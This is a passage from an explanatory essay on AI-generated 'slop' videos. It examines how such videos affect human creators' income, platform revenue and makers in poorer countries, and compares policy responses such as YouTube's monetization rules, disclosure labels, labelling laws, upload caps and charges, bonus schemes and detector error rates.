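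Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu used a similar design but counted clients' job postings. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing, coding and other work that AI could readily do had fallen 21% relative to postings for work that depended more on manual skills. After image generators appeared, postings for image creation fell 17%.

These comparisons are fairly good evidence that AI caused the losses, because a general slump in freelancing would have affected both groups. But the size of the effect could be quite different for video channels. The freelancers' clients replaced them with a tool the clients used themselves, while a human history channel that loses viewers to an AI one is competing for an audience.

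A stock-image marketplace is a closer parallel. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied one that began to accept AI-generated pictures. The number of pictures on sale grew rapidly, and buyers benefited from the variety and bought more. The change hurt people who made pictures without AI, and many of them left. The parallel with a feed is still imperfect, because marketplace customers search for a picture they need and pay for the one they choose.

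For video, the evidence is mostly complaints. In 2025 the technology news site 404 Media described a flood of AI-generated "boring history" videos, hours-long videos that help people fall asleep. People who research and narrate their own history videos told the site that the AI versions were drowning them out. In Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*, 404 Media co-founder Jason Koebler claimed more broadly that mass-produced AI slop is crushing artists and photographers by diverting attention from them.

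The makers of history videos know their own audience figures, and their explanation is plausible. A sleepy viewer needs only one video a night, so an AI video that someone chooses probably does replace a human one. But these losses are self-reported, and a channel's recorded views can fall for many reasons. In August 2025, for example, recorded views dropped suddenly on many YouTube channels, and YouTube said ad blockers may have interfered with the count. Makers whose audiences grew also had little reason to contact a reporter about AI.

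A better test would use the uneven spread of AI video across subjects. Kapwing classified most of the children's videos in its TikTok sample as AI slop but hardly any of the fashion videos. If AI filler takes income from human makers, people who animate nursery rhymes should have lost far more than people who make fashion videos since generators improved, after adjusting for how each group was doing before. Researchers could then repeat the comparison for a subject flooded with cheap human-made clips. The first comparison alone could show that AI filler reduces human makers' income, but not that it does so more per view than human filler.

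### When AI reuses another maker's research

Losing viewers may also affect how hard people work. Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, model makers who can use AI to draw on one another's work. In one version, the quality of a maker's video is

Q = x × (q + s)

where x is the maker's effort, from 0 to 1, q is what they can do alone, and s is what AI lets them take from other people's efforts.

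Suppose a historian has a q of 0.5 and takes nothing from anyone. A rival has a q of only 0.1 but can use AI to turn the historian's research into a script, which adds as much as 0.4. If both make a full effort, their videos are equally good. If they share a payment pool in proportion to quality, each gets half.

If the historian does half as much research, her quality falls to 0.25, but the rival's also falls, to 0.3, because there is less to copy. Her share drops by five percentage points, from 50% to 45%. Without the copying, it would have dropped by 12 points, from 83% to 71%. Copying therefore gives her less reason to do the extra research, and both videos get worse.

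These numbers are only an illustration, and the paper is theoretical, with no data from actual makers. It also shows that competition for shares may never stabilize, because each maker keeps adjusting to the others. Ohayon and colleagues propose paying makers according to the quality of their own work, so that a rival's gain doesn't automatically reduce their share.

A person who retells a historian's documentary by hand has the same effect on the historian as one who uses AI. But AI can do this in minutes and change the wording enough to make the copying hard to prove, which is a reason to expect more of it. This might be the most serious economic harm on this list, because viewers eventually lose the research as well.

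### Makers in poorer countries

Each loss in the dilution table is also income for someone else. An NPR report published by Michigan Public describes Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines. His YouTube channel shows an animated kitten and his muscular father, who in one clip is stuck in a swimming pool full of slime. The channel had nearly 600,000 subscribers and almost 500 million views. In its best month it earned Garilao $9,000, more than he could expect to make in a year at an entry-level job.

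Garilao makes one or two clips a day and spends an hour or two on each, so he worked between 31 and 124 hours that month. He therefore earned at least $70 an hour, although older clips presumably brought in some of the money. Making the clips also takes a lot more effort than typing one sentence. Garilao says he makes up stories that he finds funny, which could be true even if the videos exist "purely to be engaged with", as a critic in the same article says.

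Low wages affect entry in much the same way as AI. If a year's pay is under $9,000, Garilao gives up less than $9 in wages by spending two hours on a clip. An American who could earn $20 an hour gives up $40 to make the same clip. Both can reach the same audience. YouTube divides its Shorts money by the country where people watch, so a maker in Manila with American viewers gets a share of the American pool and benefits from American advertising rates. TikTok's programme, by contrast, accepts only makers from a short list of countries.

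This business doesn't require AI either. Cinque describes "meme factories" in Indonesia, India and China that post to groups supporting One Nation, an Australian party, without really knowing who its leader is.

One way to weigh the income of makers in poorer countries against other people's losses is to assume, as economists often do, that a given sum matters more to a poorer person. Economists may, for instance, measure well-being by the logarithm of income. By that measure, if a student with $8,000 a year gains $9,000 and a video maker with $60,000 loses $9,000, the student's gain in well-being is more than four times the video maker's loss. The total loss would be smaller still if it were spread over a thousand makers.

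That is a strong point in favour of makers like Garilao, and people who complain about slop rarely mention it. But a reporter found him because he had succeeded, while the teenager in Ouagadougou earned €7 from millions of views. The makers who lose viewers to AI-generated kittens may well be other students in the Philippines, since they compete for much the same audience. And if new makers keep joining until the average clip only covers its costs, their gains will shrink even though the clips remain.

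The calculation also leaves out viewers. If a historian gives up making videos, everyone who would have learned from her loses something that a video of a kitten in a slime pool doesn't replace. A maker's poverty also doesn't excuse deceiving people. Garilao's video doesn't deceive anyone, because nobody could think a kitten asking its father for permission to swim was real.

None of this benefit depends on AI itself. A student who earned $9,000 by filming a real kitten would have gained as much, and other makers would have lost as much. But AI did let someone without a studio or a team of animators enter the business. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* also values that access because many people have ideas but lack the skill or equipment to turn them into videos.

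### Selling courses to would-be makers

Some people earn money by teaching others to make filler. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* predicts that automated production will create a market for the "AI Slop Guru". After the coup video, the teenager in Ouagadougou offered coaching on a small scale. In 2024, 404 Media traced many of the AI pictures then filling Facebook to people in countries such as India, Vietnam and the Philippines, and found local influencers teaching others to make them.

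A teacher who sells a course on making these clips can profit even if the students as a group lose money. Suppose 1,000 people each pay $50 for a course and then upload 100 clips that cost 20 cents each, with the same odds and prizes as before. Together they can expect 100 hits, worth $50,000 in total. They spend $50,000 on the course and $20,000 on clips, so they can expect to lose $20,000 overall. About 905 of them never have a hit and lose $70 each. The other 95 make money, and the teacher can quote them in advertisements for the course.

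Real courses may improve people's odds, and some tutorials, like the teenager's, are free. But a teacher with a dependable method would create competitors by selling it. Before AI video, people sold courses in "YouTube automation", which meant hiring freelancers to write, narrate and edit videos for channels whose owner never appeared. Students of those courses needed more money to start, which presumably limited how many tried. Cheap generators let teachers recruit people who have very little money and can't easily afford to lose it.

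People who post filler can also make money when the platform pays them nothing. Weedon and colleagues describe "Shrimp Jesus", a set of AI pictures from 2024 that combined Jesus with shrimp. Spam networks posted many of them on Facebook to attract attention and later sent users to scam sites or pages full of adverts.

### What platforms gain

YouTube's advertising revenue reached $11.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 13% more than a year earlier, according to PPC Land. Nobody outside the company knows how much people would have watched without AI filler, so the growth can't be credited to it. The platform gains if filler keeps people watching for longer, but if filler only replaces other videos, viewers see about as many adverts as before.

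YouTube can also gain from filler that it doesn't pay for. Take the $1,000,000 of advertising in the dilution table, leaving aside the cost of music. If paid makers get all the views, they receive 45%, or $450,000, and YouTube keeps $550,000. If unpaid filler replaces a quarter of those views, the paid makers receive $337,500 and YouTube keeps $662,500. YouTube gains $112,500 even though people watch no more than before. Again, the gain is the same whether people or AI made the unpaid filler.

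Meta has a similar incentive with false stories. In *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program*, Docot (2026) argues that Facebook rewards views of AI-generated disinformation and that corrections arrive only after those views have earned money.

Platforms also have financial reasons to limit filler. Viewers who get tired of it may leave, advertisers may object to appearing beside it, and platforms have to pay to store and moderate it. YouTube doesn't pay for slideshows with little commentary or for AI content that looks mass-produced from a template. *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the platform also stopped paying for AI-generated music in December 2026. YouTube probably wouldn't adopt these policies if it wanted as much filler as possible, even if it keeps some of the money it no longer pays out.

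Stratechery argues that more content benefits whichever company has the most popular way of distributing it, which helps Meta and YouTube. But it also suggests that people may dislike seeing AI videos mixed with human ones, in which case an app that kept them separate could draw viewers away from both companies. Sora's closure makes that threat look smaller than it did in 2025.

Platforms that build generators have a further interest in AI filler. Google makes the video generator Veo and owns YouTube, while Meta has an AI video feed called Vibes. Koebler thinks this is why platforms have been reluctant to act against it. In his view, they put up with annoying clips now because they expect AI to make most online content within five years and people to want it.

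In the entry example, 2,500 AI uploads at 20 cents each cost $500, which is also what their makers earn from the one hit among them. If the whole cost is a fee for using a generator, the company that sells the generator ends up with all of the makers' income. If that company also owns the platform, it gets back everything it paid the makers and keeps its own share of the advertising revenue, though it has to pay to run the generator. With human filler at $20 a video, the same $500 would go to the people who made 25 videos.

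In practice, makers also spend money on editing software, and many use a generator from a company that doesn't own the platform, as Garilao does with Kling. A platform may also give its generator away, as Google did when it added Veo to Shorts, and then the platform pays for every failed clip. Still, two filler channels can get the same views, receive the same payment and take the same amount of income from other makers, while one uses its income to pay freelancers and the other uses it to pay a technology company.

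## Choosing a rule: origin, quality, disclosure or volume

A platform that wants less filler has to decide which uploads to act against. People who accept the equivalence claim will probably favour an origin-neutral rule, based only on a video's quality or its maker's behaviour. People who reject the claim may want an origin-based rule, which treats a video differently if AI made it. But someone who thinks an AI clip is no worse than an equally bad filmed one could still support an origin-based rule if looking for AI were the easiest way to find bad videos.

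### YouTube's rule against repetitive channels

YouTube's main rules on filler determine which channels earn money, and a channel that breaks them can usually stay on the site. In July 2025 the company renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content". YouTube defined this as mass-produced or repetitive material, including anything "easily replicable at scale". In July 2026 it replaced that heading with three categories, which YouTube's policy page describes as follows:

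- Generic or repetitive content: videos that look as if they came from a template, or that may feel repetitive to someone who watches several in a row from one channel.
- Unsatisfying or off-putting content: videos that rely heavily on emotionally manipulative formulas, copy existing formats until they feel interchangeable, or seem designed to shock people just to get views.
- AI personas related to sensitive topics: AI-generated characters who pose as human experts on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics.

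YouTube made the wording of its monetization policy stricter in 2026, although Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying "This is not a new policy". Matt Halprin, who runs trust and safety at YouTube, said much the same in an interview that Net Influencer describes. Under the 2025 version, a channel could earn money if the average viewer could "clearly tell" its videos apart. Under the 2026 version, each video must also have "creative, educational, or other value". YouTube also dropped the phrase about replication at scale, which describes almost anything from a generator, however good. The new text therefore sets a higher standard for quality but gives less reason to exclude a video just because AI made it.

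The first two categories apply to human-made videos too. In 2025 the company said its payment rules apply "regardless of how the content was made", according to PPC Land's *Google clarifies YouTube monetization policies amid creator confusion*. Halprin said a channel with too much off-putting content can lose its pay whether or not it uses AI, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube explains what can stop a channel getting paid*.

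If the woman uploads 365 clips of her cat pushing a glass off the counter, she breaks this rule, because YouTube's examples of what it won't pay for include characters in "the same situation over and over again with the same outcome". The man's channel breaks the rule for the same reason. Garilao's channel probably complies, because the kitten and his muscular father have a new story in each clip, and YouTube accepts AI used to show "a unique character and narrative you invented".

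The rule catches repetition better than it catches bad videos. Demand Media's videos covered thousands of different subjects, so many might have passed even if their advice was useless. Words like "unsatisfying" also leave a lot to the reviewer's taste. According to Stuff (2026), Halprin counts copies of popular tutorials as repetitive, but another lesson on a common task, such as mending a zip, may help a viewer who didn't understand the earlier ones.

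### Where YouTube singles out AI

Two of YouTube's examples of unacceptable videos mention AI: AI content made from generic templates, and unrelated AI clips stitched together to shock viewers. Mentioning AI makes little difference, since a person who did the same with stock footage would break the same rules.

The category on AI personas does depend on origin. A channel where an AI "doctor" gives health advice can't earn money, and YouTube lists no exception for correct advice or a clear label. The category doesn't cover an actor in a white coat who gives the same advice, though other rules might. Harm to viewers is a weak reason to treat the two differently, since neither has a medical licence. Ease of enforcement is a better reason. To apply a neutral rule against false experts, YouTube would have to check people's qualifications, but it already knows that a generated doctor has none.

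YouTube adopted a plainer origin-based rule for music in December 2026. It began to exclude fully AI-generated tracks from music subscription payouts, which it says "should benefit the people who make the music", as Hutchinson reports. Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026) notes that these tracks can still earn money from adverts. A generated song can therefore earn money when a free user plays it but not when a subscriber does.

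One explanation, from Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop*, is that subscription services pay everyone from one pool, so each AI track takes money from musicians, while YouTube is mainly an advertising business and has less reason to care. This can't be the whole explanation, because YouTube also divides its Shorts advertising money from a pool. Hutchinson points to the company's need to stay on good terms with the music industry. A few large record companies bargain for that industry, and amateur video makers have no comparable representatives.

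The music rule also requires YouTube to decide how much AI-generated material a track can contain and still qualify for payment. EconoTimes' *YouTube Tightens Subscription-Payout Rules for Fully AI-Generated Music* (2026) explains that the company sorts tracks into "Fully Gen AI", "Partly Gen AI" and "No Gen AI". A song with some AI-generated layers is partly AI and may still qualify, while routine pitch correction doesn't count as generative AI. Someone with a fully generated song therefore has a reason to add a minor recorded part, such as a tambourine, so that the song counts as partly AI.

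### Platforms that refuse to pay for AI content

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms as they stood between April and June 2025. They found explicit rules on AI content at 27 platforms, 25 of which said that AI content must obey their existing rules on things like fraud and impersonation. Only six limited how people could earn money from AI content. Of those six, the writing site Medium, the art site Pixiv and the discussion site Reddit refused to pay for it at all.

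Medium describes itself as a place "for human storytelling". Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, bans AI answers, partly because anyone who wanted one could have asked a chatbot. Yelp bans reviews that people write or revise with AI. A restaurant review is worth reading only if the reviewer ate there, so its origin matters just as it does for footage of a collapsed bridge.

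These are good reasons where readers come for a person's experience or skill. They are weaker for a feed of short comic videos, because few people open TikTok expecting a person to have made every cat video. If the purpose is to protect other makers' income, a ban on paying for AI videos also fails to cover low-quality human videos, which take just as much per view from a shared payment pool.

Platforms define AI content differently. TikTok's definition covers anything generated or modified with machine learning, while Pixiv's covers only work made entirely or mostly by AI. If the woman uses an AI tool to brighten footage of her dim kitchen, her clip is AI content by TikTok's definition but not by Pixiv's.

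A ban on pay also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose the man would earn $60 from a clip if the platform took it for human-made, and nothing if he labelled it as AI-made. A less scrupulous maker would leave off the label and keep the money until somebody caught him. Platforms can respond with heavier penalties, but those do more harm when a platform penalises someone by mistake. Medium allows no appeal from writers who lose access to its payment programme for putting AI writing behind the paywall.

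### The campaign to keep AI out of YouTube Kids

Fairplay, an American non-profit group that campaigns against marketing to children, sent Google and YouTube an open letter on 1 April 2026. According to Fairplay's *YouTube: Stop ‘AI Slop’ for Kids* (2026), 135 organisations and 102 experts signed it, including the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. They want YouTube to:

- label all AI-generated content
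- keep it out of YouTube Kids
- ban it from videos on the main site that makers mark as "Made for Kids"
- stop recommending it to anyone under 18
- give parents a switch for AI content, set to off by default
- stop investing in AI-generated videos for children

Google had recently announced a $1 million investment in Animaj, a studio that makes AI videos for young children.

The campaign's slogan is about slop, but its demands cover all AI-generated video. They would exclude a carefully checked alphabet video made with AI but allow an Elsagate-style cartoon drawn by a person. YouTube's quality rules for children's videos suit this problem better in one respect, because they don't depend on origin. They list videos that promise to teach something but get it wrong, tell jumbled stories, or put familiar characters in inappropriate situations. The sign that read "expror" and the pregnant Elsa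 both fit. In 2025 YouTube also formed a coalition with nearly 20 producers of children's videos to limit low-quality content, according to Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026).

However, the penalty for breaking these quality rules is a loss of advertising income. A toddler can still watch a video that earns nothing, so the penalty protects children only if it leads makers to stop producing such videos.

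Fairplay relies partly on "the absence of evidence that AI slop is safe for children". Nobody has shown that human-made filler is safe for toddlers either, so this argument supports caution about both. A better argument for strict treatment is that YouTube Kids does more harm by wrongly accepting a video than by wrongly rejecting one. If it rejects a suitable alphabet video, children can watch one of many others, but a two-year-old shown a video of a cat poisoning other animals can't recognise the problem, read a label or find the settings menu.

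That argument doesn't require banning videos by origin. YouTube Kids could accept only videos that an adult has watched from start to finish, which would keep out bad human-made cartoons too. This would cost more than a ban on AI video, at least if YouTube could detect AI reliably. It would also reduce the number of new videos, but toddlers are happy to watch the same video many times.

The demand that covers everyone under 18 is harder to defend. A 17-year-old studying biology can read a label, but would no longer get recommendations for a good AI animation of a cell dividing.

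### Labels and filters

A disclosure rule leaves AI video on the platform but requires its maker to say that it is AI-generated. Fourteen of the platforms in the study by Gao and colleagues had such a rule, and six of those, including YouTube and TikTok, generally required disclosure only for realistic material. That limit ties the rule fairly closely to deception. On YouTube, the man must disclose that his cat is AI-generated because viewers could take it for a real one, but the maker of a cat with human fingers doesn't have to.

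Viewers may not see the label, however. YouTube said it would put most labels in the expanded description, which people have to open, and reserve more prominent ones for subjects such as health, news and elections. Platforms can also label a video wrongly. Many add labels automatically, but Gao and colleagues found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people contest a mistaken one. A human animator whose video is wrongly labeled could lose some viewers' goodwill, because people tend to rate work lower when they think AI made it.

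Even a perfect label doesn't reduce congestion, because viewers still have to swipe past the clip. A filter can help, and unlike a ban, it leaves AI cat videos available to people who enjoy them. Pixiv lets people hide AI work from their search results, and in 2025 Pinterest announced a "see fewer" option for AI content in subjects such as beauty and art.

Missing labels weaken such a filter. Suppose 40 of the next 100 clips in a feed are AI-generated and half of those carry a label. Hiding the labelled ones leaves 80 clips, of which 20 are AI-generated, so AI's share falls from 40% to 25%. The viewer might then trust those 20 more than before, assuming the filter has removed everything artificial. As more people switch the filter on, makers lose more of their audience by labelling honestly. Five platforms in the study, including YouTube and Facebook, could penalise people who repeatedly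 failed to disclose, but only if the platform detected the unlabelled clips.

### Labelling laws

Some governments have made disclosure a legal duty:

- China: rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated text, pictures, audio and video that people distribute publicly online. When Gao and colleagues reviewed the law, no other country had nationwide rules that broad.
- European Union: under the AI Act of 2024, companies must build machine-readable marks into the output of their generators, and people who publish deepfakes in the course of their work must disclose them. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date. The European Commission later proposed more time for generators already on the market to add the marks.
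- California: the AI Transparency Act requires the largest AI companies to put hidden marks in generated pictures, video and audio, and to offer users a visible label. A 2025 amendment set August 2026 as the starting date for these companies and January 2027 for large platforms, which must let users see the origin data that a file contains.

In December 2026, California's duty on platforms, the part of its law most likely to affect what people see in a feed, was still a few weeks from taking effect.

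All three laws are origin-based, but they regulate information and don't forbid anyone to publish or get paid. None of them requires a label on a staged kitten rescue or on old flood footage with a new date. The laws also depend on marks that people can remove. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) cites research showing that some marks disappear when a user edits or screenshots a file.

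China's broad approach could also put a label on almost every video if most editing software soon uses some generative AI, and viewers would learn little from the label. A rule limited to realistic scenes avoids this, but platforms then have to decide what counts as realistic.

### Caps and charges on uploads

A cap directly limits the number of uploads, which labels and quality rules do not, and it needs no AI detector. In October 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before journals publish them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. The limit applies whether or not the submitter uses AI.

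If a video platform limited each maker to three uploads a day, the man's output would fall from 50 clips a day to three. If each clip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a hit, his chance of at least one hit in a month would fall from 78% to about 9%. The limit would not affect the woman's output of one clip a day. It would have almost completely stopped Demand Media, even though the company used human writers and film-makers.

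A cap also affects people with good reasons to upload a lot, such as a teacher with 40 lessons to publish before term starts, or a local news station. Anyone who can open 17 accounts can still upload 50 clips a day. Some serious harms also involve very few uploads. A cap would not have stopped the video of a fake coup in Paris, or Three Minutes Wisdom, which reached two billion views with 140 videos.

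A charge is more flexible, because a teacher with 40 good lessons could pay it. Suppose the first upload each day is free and each further one costs 50 cents. The woman pays nothing, and the man pays $24.50 a day. Under the invented figures used earlier for AI video, his 50 clips make an average profit of 30 cents each, or $15 a day, so the charge would leave him losing $9.50 a day. He would do better to upload one carefully chosen clip a day. The charge makes him pay for part of the congestion he causes.

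The same charge would have added less than $3,000 to the roughly $100,000 Demand Media spent each day. So the charge applies whatever a video's origin, but it falls mainly on people who publish very cheap videos, most of whom will use AI or copy other people's clips. That seems fair if each extra clip causes the same congestion, since Demand could afford to pay for its share. It is less fair to someone like the teenager in Ouagadougou, for whom 50 cents is much more money than it is for an American company. Chaimanowong cites a paper that recommends charging for AI use instead, to keep a mass of low-quality makers from driving out better ones. A platform would then need to know who was using AI.

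Platforms can also act on the behaviour that tends to accompany mass uploading. Spotify announced a filter to identify uploaders who use tactics such as duplicates, mass uploads and artificially short tracks, and to stop recommending their music. Spotify said AI makes these tactics easier, but the filter could also catch someone who uploads the same rain recording 500 times without using AI.

### A bonus for videos that earn enough

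Chaimanowong proposes a way to change makers' incentives without detecting AI. The platform would pay a fixed bonus to the maker of any video whose ordinary income reaches a threshold.

The reasoning starts from differences in taste. Among people who want pictures of a dog with a tennis ball, some want a particular breed. In the model, a person can make the version they like best at some cost, or use a generator to get a random version for nothing. The generator produces some versions too often and others too rarely. After the platform takes its share, γ, a video of type y earns

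V(y) = (1 − γ) × (p(y) ÷ q(y))^α

where p(y) is the proportion of viewers who want that type, q(y) is the proportion of videos that supply it, and α determines how strongly income responds to scarcity.

Suppose γ is 0.45, α is 0.5 and making a video by hand costs $1. A video of a common type, one whose share of videos is four times its share of viewers, earns about 28 cents. A video of a scarce type, one whose share of viewers is four times its share of videos, earns $1.10. If 95% of generated videos are of the common type and 5% are of the scarce type, a generated video earns 32 cents on average.

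| | By hand, scarce type | With a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit without a bonus | $0.10 | $0.32 |
| Average profit with a 30-cent bonus for videos that earn at least $1 | $0.40 | $0.33 |

The bonus changes the better choice for someone who could make the scarce video from using the generator to making the video by hand. The scheme is origin-neutral because any generated video that happens to earn $1 also gets the bonus.

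Chaimanowong shows that a scheme of this kind can increase the platform's profit and encourage people to make more valuable videos by hand. The work is theoretical and assumes that each maker produces at most one item, which matters a lot for filler. If the man uploaded 18,250 generated clips on the terms above, about 912 would qualify and he would collect $274 in bonuses, so the scheme gives him no reason to upload less.

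It still compares well with YouTube's 10-million-view requirement for Shorts, because its threshold applies to each video rather than a maker's total. But income is a poor measure of value in either case, since a false report that a president has fallen from power could easily earn its maker a bonus.

### Removed channels and wrongly flagged ones

In January 2026 YouTube terminated 16 channels that together had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to Constantin. Removing a channel is much more drastic than ending its pay, and YouTube reserves it for "exceptional circumstances", according to its policy page. Removal also helps other makers more, because the channel's viewers have to watch something else.

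Human video makers who don't show their faces have a reasonable complaint about this campaign if YouTube's algorithm treats a visible face as a sign of a human maker. The algorithm would then penalise a historian who narrates over old maps and favour a channel with a convincing AI-generated presenter.

Even a good automated check makes mistakes that can affect many innocent people. Suppose people upload 1,000,000 videos, 20% of which are filler, and a detector catches 90% of the filler but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would wrongly flag 40,000 videos.

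| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 180,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Other videos | 40,000 | 760,000 | 800,000 |
| Total | 220,000 | 780,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 220,000 videos the detector flags, 40,000 (18%) are flagged by mistake. Tubefilter puts YouTube's uploads at more than 20 million a day. If the detector wrongly flagged the same share of those uploads, 4%, it would make at least 800,000 mistakes a day.

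The percentage of flagged videos that are not filler depends heavily on how common filler is. If Kapwing's TikTok figures for AI slop, 57.4% of children's videos and 1.6% of fitness videos, were the true shares of filler, only 4% of the children's videos this detector flagged would be wrongly flagged, compared with 77% of the fitness videos. A platform can therefore justify stricter automatic checks on children's videos than on fitness ones, even with the same software.

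Judging whole channels reduces the errors. YouTube's reviewers can't watch everything, so they may look at a channel's main theme, its newest and most popular videos, and the ones that account for most of its viewing time. Suppose the detector checks ten videos from each channel and flags the channel only if at least five look like filler. If its mistakes are random, it will wrongly flag only about one in 16,000 channels that don't make filler, and it will catch nearly every channel that does. But, as with viewers' ratings, this doesn't help a human narrator whose flat voice sounds synthetic in all ten videos.

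The obvious remedy for that narrator is an appeal to a human reviewer. YouTube offers one for its automated checks on whether a video suits advertisers, and admits in *Monetization systems or ‘the ads algorithm’ explained* that its systems "don't always get things right". But a maker may lose most of a video's income while waiting for a decision, because many videos get most of their views in the first few days.

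### Matching the rule to the harm

Even a perfect AI detector can be a poor way to find filler. Suppose that, of the 200,000 filler videos in the last example, AI made 150,000 and people made 50,000, and that AI also made 50,000 of the other videos. The detector would flag 200,000 videos, but a quarter of them would not be filler, and it would miss a quarter of the filler. It would do worse at finding filler than the imperfect detector in the table. It would do better if nearly all filler came from AI and nearly all AI video was filler, which may be closer to the truth for toddlers' cartoons than for most subjects.

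A platform can test a rule by imagining that a person had made a video the rule penalises. If the harm would be the same but the penalty would disappear, the rule uses AI as a proxy for whatever causes the harm. That can be acceptable when the cause is hard to observe, as with the AI doctor's missing qualifications, but the platform should then expect to penalise some harmless AI videos and miss some harmful human-made ones.

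| Harm | Rule that fits | Sign of a poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers believe in an event that never happened | A ban on deceptive footage, whoever made it | A false report stays up because it carries an AI label |
| Viewers don't know that AI made a realistic scene | Disclosure | Cartoons carry labels and convincing fakes don't |
| Channels repeat one empty idea | A quality rule that covers whole channels | Plain but useful tutorials lose their pay |
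| Uploads crowd a feed | A cap or charge on volume | Teachers hit the limit while spammers open new accounts |
| Filler takes money from a shared pool | A pay rule based on originality or value to viewers | Re-uploaded clips earn money and original AI animation doesn't |
| Toddlers see disturbing or incorrect videos | Checks by an adult before publication | Elsagate cartoons pass because a person drew them |
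| Someone uses a face or voice without permission | A consent rule with quick removal | Families must report each copy separately |

A platform can use several of these rules together, but some conflict. Disclosure depends on makers being honest, and a ban on paying for AI videos penalizes those who admit using AI. A volume cap or a rule against repetition avoids this conflict, because under either one the man gains nothing by hiding how he made his cat video.
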